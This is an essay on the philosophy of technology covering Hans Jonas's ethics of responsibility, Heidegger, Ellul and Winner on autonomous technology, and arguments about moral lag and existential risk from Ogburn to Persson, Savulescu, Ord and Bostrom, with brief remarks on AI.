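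Jonas held that people have a duty to recognise their ignorance as well as to find out what they can, because predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge that gives them their power. In 1928 nobody could have predicted that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, but the chemists knew that these new gases hardly ever broke down, and somebody might have asked where they would go.

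The later history of CFCs is more encouraging than Jonas's theory. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Scientists did foresee the harm, but it took them 46 years. By then industry depended on the gases, a problem David Collingridge later described as a general dilemma. Jonas showed that people may act long before they can foresee the results, but not that their foresight must always come too late.

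People had also begun to apply technology to themselves. Jonas gave the example of slowing or stopping ageing. If people lived much longer, there would have to be fewer births, and fewer people would see the world for the first time. He admitted his bias and did not offer a verdict. He argued that earlier moral principles could not settle the question either, because they took the length of a human life for granted.

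### The new imperative

Jonas thought that Kant's test of universal law could not protect future people, because a generation could without contradiction will its own happiness even if that made later generations miserable or prevented them from existing. A Kantian has a good answer to part of this objection. If every generation had used up what its successors needed, the present one would have nothing to use up, so nobody could will that maxim for all generations. But this answer does not apply to a generation that decides to be the last.

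Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to public policy rather than private conduct, because only collective action has effects on this scale. He used "genuine" to mean that survival was not enough, since a drugged and perfectly contented population might last for ever without living a genuinely human life.

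Jonas's imperative requires humanity to continue even if unhappiness persistently outweighs happiness. Chernilo, in *Responsibility*, quotes his later view that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide, but that mankind never does. Jonas thought people owed this duty to "the idea of Man" and not to particular future individuals. This avoids the puzzle of how anyone could wrong people by never bringing them into existence, but he then has the harder task of explaining why living people should owe such a duty to an idea.

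He also asked whether the biosphere had a claim on people for its own sake, a question he left open in 1972. He later held that every living thing is an end in itself, and that humans' only advantage over other living things is that they can take responsibility for them.

### The heuristics of fear

In the lecture, Jonas had little hope that fear would make people obey such an imperative. Fear works against dangers close enough to harm the people who cause them, but the most important dangers are distant. Only awe of the sacred could have forbidden such risks outright, and he thought philosophers could no longer rely on religion.

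Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979), gave fear a larger role. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, distinguishes this fear from the kind Thomas Hobbes described, which seizes a person when violent death is near. Jonas's kind takes effort, and he argues that people have a duty to imagine the distant effects of their actions and then to let that idea move them, even though they will not share the fate of those affected.

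Jonas treated fear as a heuristic, a method of discovery. He thought people recognise evil more easily than good, and often learn what they value only when they see it threatened. He mentioned Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where a reader who recoils from the cheerful, drugged citizens learns that he wants something besides contentment, even if the novel is not an accurate forecast. In *Heurystyka strachu*, Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) also defends fear as a guide to what matters.

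Jonas also wanted fear to help people decide. He thought that when the stakes are ultimate and foresight is short, they should give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss. This rule needs a separate argument, because Huxley's novel may show readers what they care about without being evidence that a particular drug will lead to such a society. If every frightening story counted against a project, its opponents could stop it by inventing one.

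Jonas thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because they warn people in order to prevent the disaster. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, repeats this point in his defence. The argument is fair to Molina and Rowland, since governments acted on their warning. It is a weaker defence of Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. They did not, mainly because farmers were growing more food, which they had begun to do before he wrote.

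### What Jonas owed to Anders

Since the 1950s, Anders had been urging people to find the courage to be afraid, and he had told them to treat later generations as neighbours. He and Jonas had been friends since they met in Edmund Husserl's seminar in Freiburg in the 1920s. Grelz (2025), in *Are We Creating a "World Without Us"?*, argues that Anders anticipated Jonas's idea of global responsibility and probably influenced it. She points out that Jonas, in his *Philosophical Essays* (1974), recommends a healthy fear of "our own 'Promethean' power", which sounds very like Anders.

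Grelz also reports that Jonas wrote to Anders before the book appeared, apologising for coming too close to Anders's arguments. Anders replied that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father. Both letters she cites are from Anders, so her evidence for the apology seems indirect. But the publication dates leave little doubt that Anders made the arguments first.

Jonas's argument from ignorance is more his own. Anders wrote mostly about people who know roughly what a bomb will do but cannot picture or feel it. Even the most imaginative chemist in 1928 might not have pictured a hole in the ozone layer.

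### A good bet that Jonas would refuse

Suppose a project offers a gain of 100 with probability 0.999 and a loss of 50,000 with probability 0.001. Its expected value, the average result if people could repeat it many times, is

0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 50,000 = 99.9 − 50 = +49.9

A large insurance company would gladly take this bet, but Jonas forbids it when the possible loss is the end of humanity. His axiom is that "the existence or the essence of man as a whole" must never become a stake in human action.

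There is good reason to distrust the average here, because an insurer can recover a loss on one policy over the next thousand, but humanity cannot recover from extinction. If humanity accepted a thousand such projects one after another, each with an independent 0.001 risk of extinction, the overall chance of extinction would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even though each project looks sensible by itself.

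A defender of expected value can reply that 50,000 was too small a figure for the loss. If the loss is anything above 99,900, the project has a negative expected value, and no special axiom is needed to reject it. Jonas would share the conclusion but not the reasoning, because it implies that a large enough gain could justify the risk. Calling the loss infinite would not help him either. Almost everything people do on a large scale carries some tiny chance of ending humanity, so nearly every option would have an expected value of minus infinity, and the calculation could no longer rank them.

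### When refusing is also a risk

Suppose that without the project humanity faces a 0.002 chance of extinction from another cause, and that the project would remove that risk. Defence against asteroids might be like this. In 1994 Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that a system able to push an asteroid away from the earth could also push one towards it. On these figures, people risk everything with probability 0.001 if they build the system and 0.002 if they do not. Both courses carry a prophecy of doom, so the axiom seems to forbid both.

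Jonas could say that the axiom covers only risks people create by acting. People in the asteroid case should then refuse to act, even though refusing doubles the chance of extinction. This fits badly with his own view of responsibility. A parent who refuses a child's operation because surgery is dangerous is still responsible if the child dies of the illness. Jonas did allow a statesman to stake his nation's existence to avert a supreme evil, though never for the sake of progress. That exception does not settle the asteroid case, because extinction is both the evil people want to avert and the one they would be risking.

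The sensible course is to choose the smaller risk, but that means comparing probabilities instead of obeying a prohibition. Jonas meant his rule for cases where nobody has reliable probabilities to compare.

Dinneen says it is generally accepted that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the broader objection that the strong form of this principle is paralysing, because every option carries risks. A government that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, which also kills people. The principle seems to give it guidance only because it considers one danger and neglects the other.

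Jonas's rule is narrower than the principle Sunstein attacked. It concerns the existence or essence of humanity, so it does not apply to most decisions about power stations or medicines. Sunstein accepted that special precautions make sense against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided regulators also consider their costs and the new risks they bring. But the word "essence" makes Jonas's rule broad again. Someone who thinks ageing is part of being human could use the rule to forbid research that would keep millions of people healthy.

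A defender can also say that the rule at least decides cases where only the project threatens ruin and refusing it means giving up some comfort or profit. Jonas thought most of the great technological gambles of his time were like this. Even then, people can respond to their ignorance without refusing the project. They can test a thing on a small scale where they can undo it, or they can stay with what they have made and look after it, as Bruno Latour advised in direct opposition to Jonas's call for restraint.

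### The newborn child

Jonas still had to explain why humanity ought to exist. He thought science had made this hard by describing nature, and then people, as free of value, and that people were therefore losing faith in norms just when they most needed them.

Jonas modelled responsibility on a parent's care for a newborn baby. The baby has no contract with anyone and can do nothing in return, yet Jonas held that its "mere breathing" places a duty on those around it to take care of it. Future people also depend on others who have power over them, and they too have nothing to bargain with. The comparison is strongest here, because theories that base duties on mutual advantage have trouble explaining duties to either.

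Jonas based the model on a theory of living things. Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep taking in matter and replacing its own substance to go on existing. Jonas concluded that its survival matters to the organism itself, and that nature contained purposes long before there were people. He thought it intuitively certain that being able to have purposes is better than having none. He inferred that beings with purposes ought to exist, and that whoever has power over them ought to protect them.

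The usual objection, which goes back to David Hume, is that no statement of fact establishes what ought to be. The malaria parasite also strives to stay alive, and few people think they have a duty to help it. Someone who hears an abandoned baby crying and walks on has behaved terribly but has not made a mistake in logic. Strachan Donnelley, in the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*, replies that the gap between "is" and "ought" is unbridgeable only if nature contains no values, and that materialists assume this without showing it. He also thinks critics who accuse Jonas of reading values into nature assume the point in dispute.

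Donnelley may be right that the critics have not refuted Jonas, but his reply changes the argument. If people must first accept that nature contains values, Jonas has not derived values from neutral facts about life. Dinneen points to an endnote in which Jonas admits that his basic axiom "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two views that are equally possible logically.

The comparison with parents also helps less with motivation than Jonas hoped. Parents usually love a baby they can see and hear, but people alive today can't see or hear those who will live in 2500. Chernilo doubts that Jonas's appeal to nature motivates people any better than Kant's appeal to reason, which Jonas criticised as too weak.

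People can accept much of Jonas's imperative without his metaphysical theory of nature. They may want their grandchildren to have a habitable planet, or think it would be a terrible waste if human history ended early. But on these grounds, survival is a very great good that they may sometimes have to weigh against others. Jonas's absolute prohibition on gambling with humanity's survival, whatever the gain, depends on that theory.

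### Rule by the well informed

Jonas remarked in his lecture that "the non-existent has no lobby," and he doubted that elected governments could represent future people, who cannot vote or complain. In the later book he considered a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He thought a communist state, once it had given up its dreams of abundance, might be better at imposing frugality than a capitalist democracy. He wondered whether rulers might have to deceive their people for the sake of the future, as Plato suggested with his noble lie. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside and others have accused him of ecological authoritarianism.

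Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as another use of the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas described the tyranny so that readers would accept sacrifices freely before anyone had to force them. Jonas did hope that the grim truth might inspire the many and not only the few. But he also wrote that the solution lay in restraint, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", so he was proposing compulsion as a fallback as well as warning of it.

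The historical evidence was against Jonas on planning. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and most of the sea dried up. Rulers who silence critics and deceive the public are also badly placed to carry out the duty to know, because people stop telling them what is going wrong. Grelz reports that Anders rejected a new authoritarian order for a different reason, that it would take decisions even further out of people's hands.

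Democracies have protected future generations somewhat better than Jonas expected. Since 1994 the German constitution has obliged the state to protect the natural foundations of life out of responsibility towards future generations. In 2021 the Constitutional Court found part of a climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030. The judges restrained a present majority without anyone having to lie to it. But the complainants were alive, many of them young, so the unborn still had no lobby of their own.

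Chernilo raises a difficulty about fairness among the living that no form of government removes. A poor country may need to burn coal to give its people a decent life today. Jonas forbade sacrificing future humanity, but he didn't say how much today's poor may have to give up for its sake.

### Applying Jonas to intelligent machines

In *The Ethics of Responsibility*, Wojewoda (2025) applies three of Jonas's ideas to AI. Designers and users should think through possible harms before they occur. They cannot expect a machine to behave responsibly in return, so the responsibility remains with them. As their machines operate more independently, designers and users gain more power over others but see less of its effects.

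His main example is Lavender. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army used this system in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, even though it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The army has denied using AI to identify militants. If the report is accurate, the case is grave, but the old rule against killing innocent people is enough to condemn it. It doesn't require a new ethics of the distant future, because the victims were alive at the time and the officers knew the error rate.

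León Casero (2025), in *La crisis de la responsabilidad individual en las sociedades tecnológicas*, thinks that Jonas did not go far enough. León Casero relies on the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's distinction between trivial and non-trivial machines. A trivial machine, such as a light switch, always responds to the same input in the same way. A non-trivial machine changes as it operates, so the same input may have a different result next time. A video recommendation system that learns from every click is non-trivial, and its users change along with it. León Casero argues that people in technological societies now live in surroundings that change in this way and have completely lost control of the effects of their actions.

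"Completely" is an exaggeration, because the company that runs the video system can measure whether viewers as a group are sleeping less, and change the system if they are, even though it cannot predict what one viewer will watch next month. León Casero's argument also counts more against an ethics for individuals than against Jonas's imperative, which was addressed to public policy. A legislature can require tests before such a system is released, or require that its owners be able to switch it off, without predicting every effect.

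## Heidegger, Ellul and Winner on means that set their own ends

Jonas addressed his imperative to lawmakers, who could decide what a technology was for and forbid it if the risk was too great. Martin Heidegger and the sociologist Jacques Ellul doubted that anyone could still make such decisions. They thought people went on choosing means, often cleverly, without really choosing what the means were for. In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) restated this view as a claim about large organisations, which makes it easier to check.

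### The river in the power station

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger accepted the common view that technology is a means to human ends, even in the case of a jet aircraft or a radar station, but thought it missed what mattered most. He described technology as a way of "revealing", meaning a way in which things show themselves to people. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025), a forest may appear to someone as sacred or merely as a supply of wood.

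Heidegger's best-known example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The pressure of the water turns turbines, the turbines drive generators, and a network of cables distributes the current. The people who run the network see the river as one component, a supplier of water pressure. The old wooden bridge had joined the two banks for hundreds of years without turning the river into a component. Heidegger imagined someone replying that the Rhine is still a river in the landscape. He answered that perhaps it is, but only as something for tour groups to inspect when the holiday industry sends them there.

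Heidegger used the term "standing-reserve" for whatever people see as, roughly, stock kept ready for use, and he called the outlook as a whole "enframing". It extends to people, as when managers speak of human resources or of a clinic's supply of patients. A forester measuring felled timber may walk the same path as his grandfather, but he now serves an industry that needs cellulose for paper, whether he knows it or not.

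On this account, people did not choose to see the world as stock and cannot simply decide to stop. In a related essay, *The Turning* (1962), Heidegger wrote that technology only seems to be a means in human hands. But he insisted that enframing is "never a fate that compels". People can notice it, and he thought noticing it was the start of a freer relationship with technology. He was less afraid of lethal machines than of people losing every other way of seeing things.

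Heidegger drew the line between old and new technology too sharply. He said that a windmill, unlike a power station, does not store energy. But medieval millers stored energy by damming streams and keeping the water in ponds until they needed it. Merchants had also floated timber down the Rhine for centuries, and lords had charged tolls on it. Heidegger could answer that earlier people also saw the river in other ways, which only modern people have lost.

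Events on the Rhine in those same years count against that answer. Campaigners in Switzerland were trying to stop a power station at Rheinau, just below the Rhine Falls. In a national vote in December 1954, more than two-thirds of voters rejected their proposal to protect the river landscape. Heidegger might have expected that result, but the campaigners plainly saw more in the river than water pressure, and a public argument about whether a landscape is worth more than electricity is an argument about ends.

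### Calculating and meditating

Heidegger distinguished two kinds of thinking in a speech he gave in October 1955 in his home town of Messkirch, in memory of a local composer. In calculative thinking, we take the conditions and the purpose as given and work out how to get results. It need not involve numbers. An engineer asking how to stop a reactor overheating is thinking this way, and so is an official planning a festival. Meditative thinking is reflection on what the whole activity means. Heidegger said that people need both kinds, and that anyone can meditate, though it takes practice. Arendt later separated knowing from thinking in much the same way.

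Heidegger feared that people would come to regard calculation as the only kind of thinking. He complained that eighteen Nobel Prize winners, meeting at Lake Constance that summer, had called science a road to a happier life without reflecting on what they were saying. This was unfair, because in the next sentence of their declaration the scientists wrote of their horror that the same science was giving humanity the means to destroy itself. They went on to ask all nations to renounce force. Heidegger also told his audience that a far greater danger would threaten once the risk of a third world war had passed, because people might then only ever calculate. That is hard to accept, since people who survive can still learn to reflect.

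Heidegger's remedy was an attitude he called releasement, in which people use technical devices but remain able to put them down. Someone who leaves their phone at home on Sundays has some idea of what he meant. Releasement is less helpful to a government deciding whether to license a reactor.

Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, applies Heidegger to gene editing and to programs such as ChatGPT. He observes that the atomic bomb had a fairly straightforward solution, never using it again, whereas people disagree about how to respond to the newer technologies and feel growing pressure to act before it is too late. Heidegger told his students in 1951 that "we are still not thinking", and Thomson argues that people will see what these technologies give them to think about only if they step back, at least briefly, from that pressure. Anxiety in Heidegger's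 sense has no object, unlike the fear of an approaching bear, and Thomson suggests that the widespread anxiety may show people that they no longer feel at home in their world.

Stepping back is good advice when people are rushing to answer the wrong question. A ministry hurrying to make its welfare system more accurate may never have asked whether a computer should rank claimants at all. But pausing has drawbacks, especially if rival AI developers carry on, and people can sometimes judge an end quite quickly. Thomson describes the outcry in 2018 when people learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the genes of twin girls to protect them from HIV. There were other ways to prevent their father from passing on the virus, so critics could see, without a new relationship with technology, that this was a poor reason for altering genes the girls might hand on to their own children.

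### Ellul and the one best means

Ellul reached a similar conclusion without a theory of how things reveal themselves. His main book came out in French in 1954 and in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*, after Aldous Huxley had praised it to the translator, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* quotes his definition of "technique" as "the totality of methods, rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", in every field of human activity. The term covers filing systems, sales scripts and training plans for sprinters as well as machines.

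Ellul thought that technique grows by what he called self-augmentation. Thousands of people each improve the methods they already use, and none of them has to decide where the whole is heading. An advance in one field makes others possible, as the internal combustion engine did for cars, aircraft and submarines. It also creates problems that people solve with more technique, as when cities that fill up with cars hire traffic engineers. In one of Ellul's own examples, small electricity networks may stay separate for a while, but this is expensive and makes the lines hard to arrange, so engineers ask to connect them. Someone then has to coordinate the connected networks, and Ellul expected that eventually only the state could do it.

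Each decision along the way does not look like a decision. If two pumps differ only in that one moves more water for less fuel, an engineer will hardly hesitate to choose it. Winner quotes Ellul's conclusion that people can decide only in favour of the most efficient technique, that this is not really choosing, and that "a machine could effect the same operation".

However, efficiency is output per unit of input, and somebody has to decide which output counts. Suppose a city can run either of two bus networks for the same money. One concentrates on busy routes and carries 60,000 passengers a day, while the other reaches every district and carries 50,000. The first is more efficient if the purpose is to carry as many passengers as possible, and the second if it is to let people without cars get around. The city can't choose between these purposes by calculation. Ellul's own wording leaves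 room for this. He says that people abandon a method that is excellent from one point of view when they find it less efficient from another, so somebody must have chosen which point of view to judge it from.

Ellul's better argument is that people often pick it without noticing, because they count what they have the means to count. If the transport office has figures for ticket sales but none for people who stayed at home, the first network will look like the only reasonable option. He similarly complained that opinion polls leave out views that do not fit a numerical scale. Winner encountered this problem when a researcher called to ask about his local gas company. He could say how strongly he agreed that its employees were prompt and courteous, but the form had no place for his views on the private ownership of utilities. If automatic decisions come about in this way, people can do something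 about them, as the transport office could by asking the people who stayed at home.

### How purposes come to fit the tools

Winner used the term "reverse adaptation" for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He thought that large technical systems rarely fit the usual picture, in which people begin with a purpose, choose a tool for it, and judge the result by that purpose.

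His example of American college entrance tests shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Universities want students who are well prepared, which includes being able to write. They have too many applicants to examine each one at length, so they rely on a test that a computer can score. The test can therefore cover only what a student can show by marking squares in pencil for about four hours. High-school students learn what is at stake and spend much of their time practising, and their teachers have less reason to set essays. In the 1970s an official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would not value writing unless the test required it. By this point "well prepared" has come to mean "good at the test", and high scores seem to confirm that the test measures the right thing.

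In 2005 the College Board added a compulsory essay to the SAT. Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, soon found that essay length predicted the marks quite well and that factual errors hardly affected them. The board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021. People had noticed the problem and tried to correct it, so they were not simply sleepwalking or helpless. But they needed an essay that graders could mark in two or three minutes, and students adjusted their writing to that.

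Winner found the same pattern in whole industries. Power companies advertised luxury electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis. After landing men on the moon, NASA proposed a space shuttle, journeys to Mars and colonies in space, always on the grounds that the country should keep its aerospace team together. Winner did not claim that every large system behaves like this, or that doing so is always bad. He compared the situation to a car that still has a driver, but whose driver's relationship with it has become problematic. Some philosophers argue that new tools can improve people's judgement of what is worth wanting.

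Winner often writes as though the system itself feared extinction and sought new work to survive, although he explains that he means large organisations of people. It is not obvious that their technology causes these organisations to seek new work. The charity that Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio had staff, volunteers and donors but no expensive machinery. It lost most of its purpose when Jonas Salk's vaccine proved effective in 1955, and three years later it took up birth defects. Expensive machinery probably adds to the pressure to find new work, because a facility such as a launch site costs a lot even when idle.

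Winner later put more weight on people's failure to pay attention. According to the course notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change and people can only watch, because it ignores the real choices that come up along the way. He prefers to say that people "willingly sleepwalk" while technology changes the world around them, a phrase that boundary 2 online quotes from his book *The Whale and the Reactor*. For example, someone who bought a mobile phone in 2000 did not decide that twenty years later he would need one to park his car or log in to his bank, and perhaps nobody else did either. Winner's account is more hopeful than Ellul's, since people can start paying attention.

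### Bicycles and missiles

Historians often find people arguing about what a machine is for, which they should seldom find if technology decided what was worth doing. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker published a study of how the bicycle got its modern form. The fashionable machine of the 1870s had a huge front wheel with the rider on top. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and rather dangerous. Many women and older men thought it was unsafe, and long skirts made it nearly impossible to ride. Manufacturers tried many other designs, and Pinch and Bijker estimate that the low "safety" bicycle took nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, to become the accepted one. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who did not mind vibration, laughed at it until riders who used it started winning. Nobody could have calculated the most efficient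 bicycle in 1880, because people had not agreed on what a bicycle should do.

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) deals with a harder case, because the accuracy of nuclear missiles seems to improve by itself. MacKenzie interviewed many of the people who worked on missile guidance and found that accuracy improved where somebody wanted it to. The US Air Force wanted missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet missile silos. The Navy at first designed its submarine missiles to threaten cities, which required much less accuracy. Airlines used similar instruments, but cared more about reliability and cost once the instruments were accurate enough for crossing an ocean. MacKenzie regarded the steady improvement in missiles as partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers and officials who expected accuracy to increase put money and work into increasing it. This explains much of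 what Ellul called self-augmentation, and it implies that the growth would slow if people stopped expecting and paying for it.

In 1993 Winner objected that studies like Pinch and Bijker's follow the groups who had a say in a design, overlook those who never had one, and pay little attention to what the finished technology does to people's lives. His objection can be taken further, because a contest within a system does not show that anyone controls the system. The Air Force and the Navy could disagree for years about how accurate a missile should be without either proposing to give up missiles. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* had already allowed for such conflicts. Ellul expected a central state to eventually direct all the large technical systems, but Winner thought these systems would be powerful enough to resist it.

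This is a fair reply, but it can make the theory impossible to refute. If uniform designs show that technology is in charge, and rival designs show only that technical systems compete, no design history could count against the theory. A better test would be whether outsiders ever impose a decision that the people running a system do not want. Winner listed the American supersonic airliner among the projects whose makers had tried to keep them alive for their own sake. Boeing badly wanted the contract, and Seattle was already losing thousands of jobs, but Congress stopped paying for the aircraft in 1971 after a long public campaign about noise, pollution and cost.

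## The claim that human morality has fallen behind human power

Congress's refusal to pay for the supersonic airliner showed that people can still reject a machine its makers want, but people who are free to decide may still decide badly. Moral lag is the claim that character, values or institutions develop more slowly than technical capacity, so that people now make much larger decisions with much the same moral resources as before. Arendt called this sort of explanation a red herring, but it is probably still the most popular version of the worry that human judgement cannot keep pace with technical power, and two popes have endorsed it.

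### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material things, such as factories and forests, from the laws, customs and beliefs by which people adjust to them. He thought that in modern times the material things usually changed first and the adjustment followed, sometimes decades later.

Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. In the late nineteenth century, powered machinery was killing and maiming American workers, but an injured man generally had to sue his employer to get any money. An Illinois commission found that only 53 per cent of those who received compensation got it within two years. Most states did not pass laws making payment nearly automatic until the 1910s. He also estimated that Americans started conserving their forests at least twenty-five years later than they should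 have.

Historians can look up when a law changed, but when it should have changed is a matter of judgement, and a factory owner in 1880 would have given a different date from his workers. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea of cultural lag, says that the idea stayed popular despite this subjectivity because it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure something. Osborne's *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist* rejects Ogburn's hypothesis altogether, partly because Ogburn assumed progress and chose his cases selectively. Rules have sometimes come first. In 1967, states agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before anyone had stationed one there.

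Ogburn's examples mostly concern laws, such as compensation acts, which a legislature can pass without changing factory owners' character. But he also asked whether culture had moved too fast for human biology, which had not changed. Floyd Allport's 1924 review, *Social Change*, called this the vital question of the last part of Ogburn's book. Later writers on moral lag often switch between institutions and human nature without saying which they mean, although the remedies are quite different.

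### Guardini and the popes

The Catholic theologian Romano Guardini wrote in *The End of the Modern World* (1950) that modern people had power over things but not yet over their own power. Pope Francis quoted Guardini's remark that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well" in his encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'* (2015), and added that responsibility, values and conscience had not developed along with technology.

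Francis thought the basic problem went deeper than training. People had adopted what he called the technocratic paradigm, treating whatever they meet as formless material to possess and reshape. This is close to Heidegger's idea that people see the world as stock. Francis called it inconceivable nowadays to use technology as a mere instrument, but he soon added that people are free to limit and direct it, as cooperatives of small producers do when they choose less polluting methods. The two statements are consistent only if "inconceivable" means "very difficult". He wanted people to slow down and warned against looking for a separate technical remedy for each problem.

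In January 2025 two Vatican departments applied this teaching to AI in a note, *Antiqua et nova*, asking that human responsibility grow in proportion to the new power. Leo XIV, who became pope that May, quoted the note in a message a month later. According to Vatican News, he warned that access to data, however vast, is not intelligence, and that young people should be helped rather than hindered as they reach for maturity and real responsibility. This extends Guardini's complaint, because a technology that increases people's power might also make it harder for them to learn to use that power.

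Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports his warning that the race to build AI could become a new Tower of Babel. The theologian Anna Rowlands (2026), who spoke at the launch, said Guardini's remark about training runs through the text "like a connecting thread". She also said people must be free to choose whether to use these technologies at work, in education and in their families. The day after signing the encyclical, Leo set up a commission on AI drawn from seven Vatican institutions, according to Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*.

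Guardini's remark is too general. Airline pilots and surgeons train for years to use dangerous powers, and they are probably better prepared than most medieval kings were for theirs. The remark is more plausible about people who gain power without such preparation, such as the founder of a software company whose product suddenly has a hundred million users.

### A psychology for small groups

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the fullest argument for moral lag in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They had already defended its main steps in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), where they point out that for most of human history people lived in societies small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. They think human moral psychology is still adapted to those conditions. Sotala explains in *Book review* (2012) that feelings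 such as a sense of fairness lead people to make sacrifices for those they know, whereas problems like climate change call for sacrifices on behalf of everyone. For example, a man who would drive all night to help his brother may object to paying slightly more for electricity to protect strangers from floods.

Persson and Savulescu also argue that it is easier to do harm than good. Most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day, but few will ever have the chance to save as many people. A life depends on many conditions, they argue, and removing any one of them ends it, while a rescuer secures only one and relies on the rest already being in place.

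The bioethicist John Harris found this claim totally implausible in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner over Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu replied that Schuringa could save them only because somebody else had put them in danger. Harris's example of the smallpox vaccine is harder to answer, since the vaccine protects people permanently. Persson and Savulescu pointed out that eradicating smallpox took ten years and the cooperation of every country, and that someone who released the virus in the world's major airports could kill as many people as eradication saved, much faster.

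Persson and Savulescu are right that harm is easier than benefit in the most extreme case. A single act might end all worthwhile life on earth, which they call Ultimate Harm, but no single act could guarantee that such life will continue forever. However, this asymmetry has existed since the simplest weapons, so it does not explain why the danger is greater now. They explain the increase by the number of people who have the means to cause such harm. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states could destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will be able to do so this century, with biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism.

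### A thousand people with a small chance each

Suppose that 1,000 people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 per cent a year. Over ten years it is about 63 per cent. If 10,000 people have the means, it is 63 per cent in a single year. The figures are invented, but they show how the danger can grow even if nobody becomes any worse than people were before.

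Halving either each person's chance or the number of people with the means would reduce the yearly risk to 4.9 per cent. To bring it down to one in a thousand by moral improvement alone, each person would have to become about a hundred times less dangerous, which neither a good school system nor a drug is likely to achieve.

The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly among these people. If 999 of them would never cause a catastrophe and the last has a 9.5 per cent chance of doing so, the total risk is the same, but morally improving the 999 would not reduce it. Even kind and conscientious people could cause a catastrophe by accident. Harris pointed out that incompetent or stupid people could also misuse such weapons, and Persson and Savulescu agreed.

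### Ord and Bostrom on power and wisdom

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity's power has grown enormously since 1945 while its wisdom has grown only falteringly, if at all. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that would destroy humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years. He wants people first to make humanity safe and then to spend a long time reflecting on what kind of future they want, but he does not conclude that they should give up technology.

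Ord uses "wisdom" partly to mean something quite practical. He reports that the body supporting the international ban on biological weapons had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. This is good evidence of neglect, but weaker evidence that humanity lacks the maturity to handle its power, because governments could pay for forty more inspectors next year without becoming wiser in general.

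In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly beneficial balls and some mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. In a population of millions, a few people would always be willing to do it. Physicists did not know beforehand that making a nuclear explosion would be so much harder.

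Bostrom does not think governments could rely on changing everyone's motives in time. If such an invention is possible, he argues, they would need extremely effective policing to stop individuals and much stronger global governance to stop states. He describes an extreme version of this policing, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers alert officials to suspicious behaviour. He says such an invention might require this surveillance system, but he does not recommend building the system today.

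Surveillance targets the few dangerous people in the calculation, whom general moral improvement may miss. But it also gives great power to whoever runs it, and if rulers' morality lags behind their power, it will lag here too. A tyrant with such a system could be almost impossible to overthrow, so a government that used it to remove many small risks might itself become a large one. Ord counts permanent tyranny among the existential catastrophes, and Bostrom also acknowledges the danger.

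### Moral enhancement and the freedom to fall

Persson and Savulescu want scientists to supplement moral education by looking for drugs or genetic treatments that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They call this moral bioenhancement. Harris quotes their 2008 admission that such treatment was possible "only to a very small extent". In 2010 the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity. The volunteers became less willing to endorse harming one person to save several others. But they also became less likely to punish unfair offers by rejecting them in a game about sharing money.

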